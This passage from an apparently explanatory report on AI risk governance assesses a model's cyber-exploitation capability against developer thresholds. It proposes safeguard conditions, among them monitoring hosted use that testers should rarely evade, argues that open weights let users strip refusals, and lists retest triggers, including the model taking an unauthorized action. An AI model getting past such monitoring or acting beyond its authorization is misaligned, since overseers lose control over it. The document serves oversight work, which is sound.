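The model crosses OpenAI's High threshold and probably Amazon's. The developer treats it as below Critical for now, but records the question about hardened systems as open, because two browsers are too few to show whether the model could exploit "many" systems. To answer that question, the developer chooses 20 hardened products and sets a budget for each before testing. Even if the model fails on all 20, its true success rate could be as high as about 17%, so the developer records that limit too.

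**Safeguards.** Stelling and colleagues recommend setting a measurable condition that safeguards must meet at each level of risk. The conditions below are judgements, and another assessor might set them differently.

| Safeguard | Condition to meet |
|---|---|
| Keep the weights private and give vetted maintainers and security teams access | Maintainers have fixed at least 80% of the serious flaws that the model found, and users have had a month to install the fixes |
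| Monitor the hosted model for exploit-building and intrusions | Outside testers with realistic budgets rarely get a complete exploit past the monitoring |
| Run security tests on an isolated network | A second team has confirmed that the model can't reach the internet |
| Protect the weights from theft | An outside team has tried to steal them and failed |

The developer should not publish the weights yet. OpenAI's wording requires a model rated High to have safeguards against misuse that still work after release. Users of an open model can remove its refusals, so there is almost no way to release a High model openly under that wording. Withholding the weights leaves defenders without vetted access worse off, including small projects abroad, so the developer should offer to scan their code. If another company publishes an equally capable model first, withholding this one protects much less,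 and the developer should reconsider the decision.

**Events that force a retest.** The record names the person responsible for starting a new assessment when any of these occurs:

- The developer trains the model further on security or long tasks, whatever the amount of compute.
- The model's score on any hazard test rises by more than chance would explain.
- Someone publishes a scaffold that clearly improves a comparable model at exploit-building or network attacks.
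- The developer plans to release the weights, allow users to train the model or relax its monitoring.
- An evaluator finds that a setting or scoring error affected an earlier result.
- Investigators link the model to a real attack, or the model takes an unauthorized action.
- Sixty days pass without any of these. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 just 59 days after releasing GLM-5.2.

If the developer later publishes the weights, it keeps the same list. It could no longer withdraw the model in response to a new finding, but it could still warn maintainers which skill had improved.
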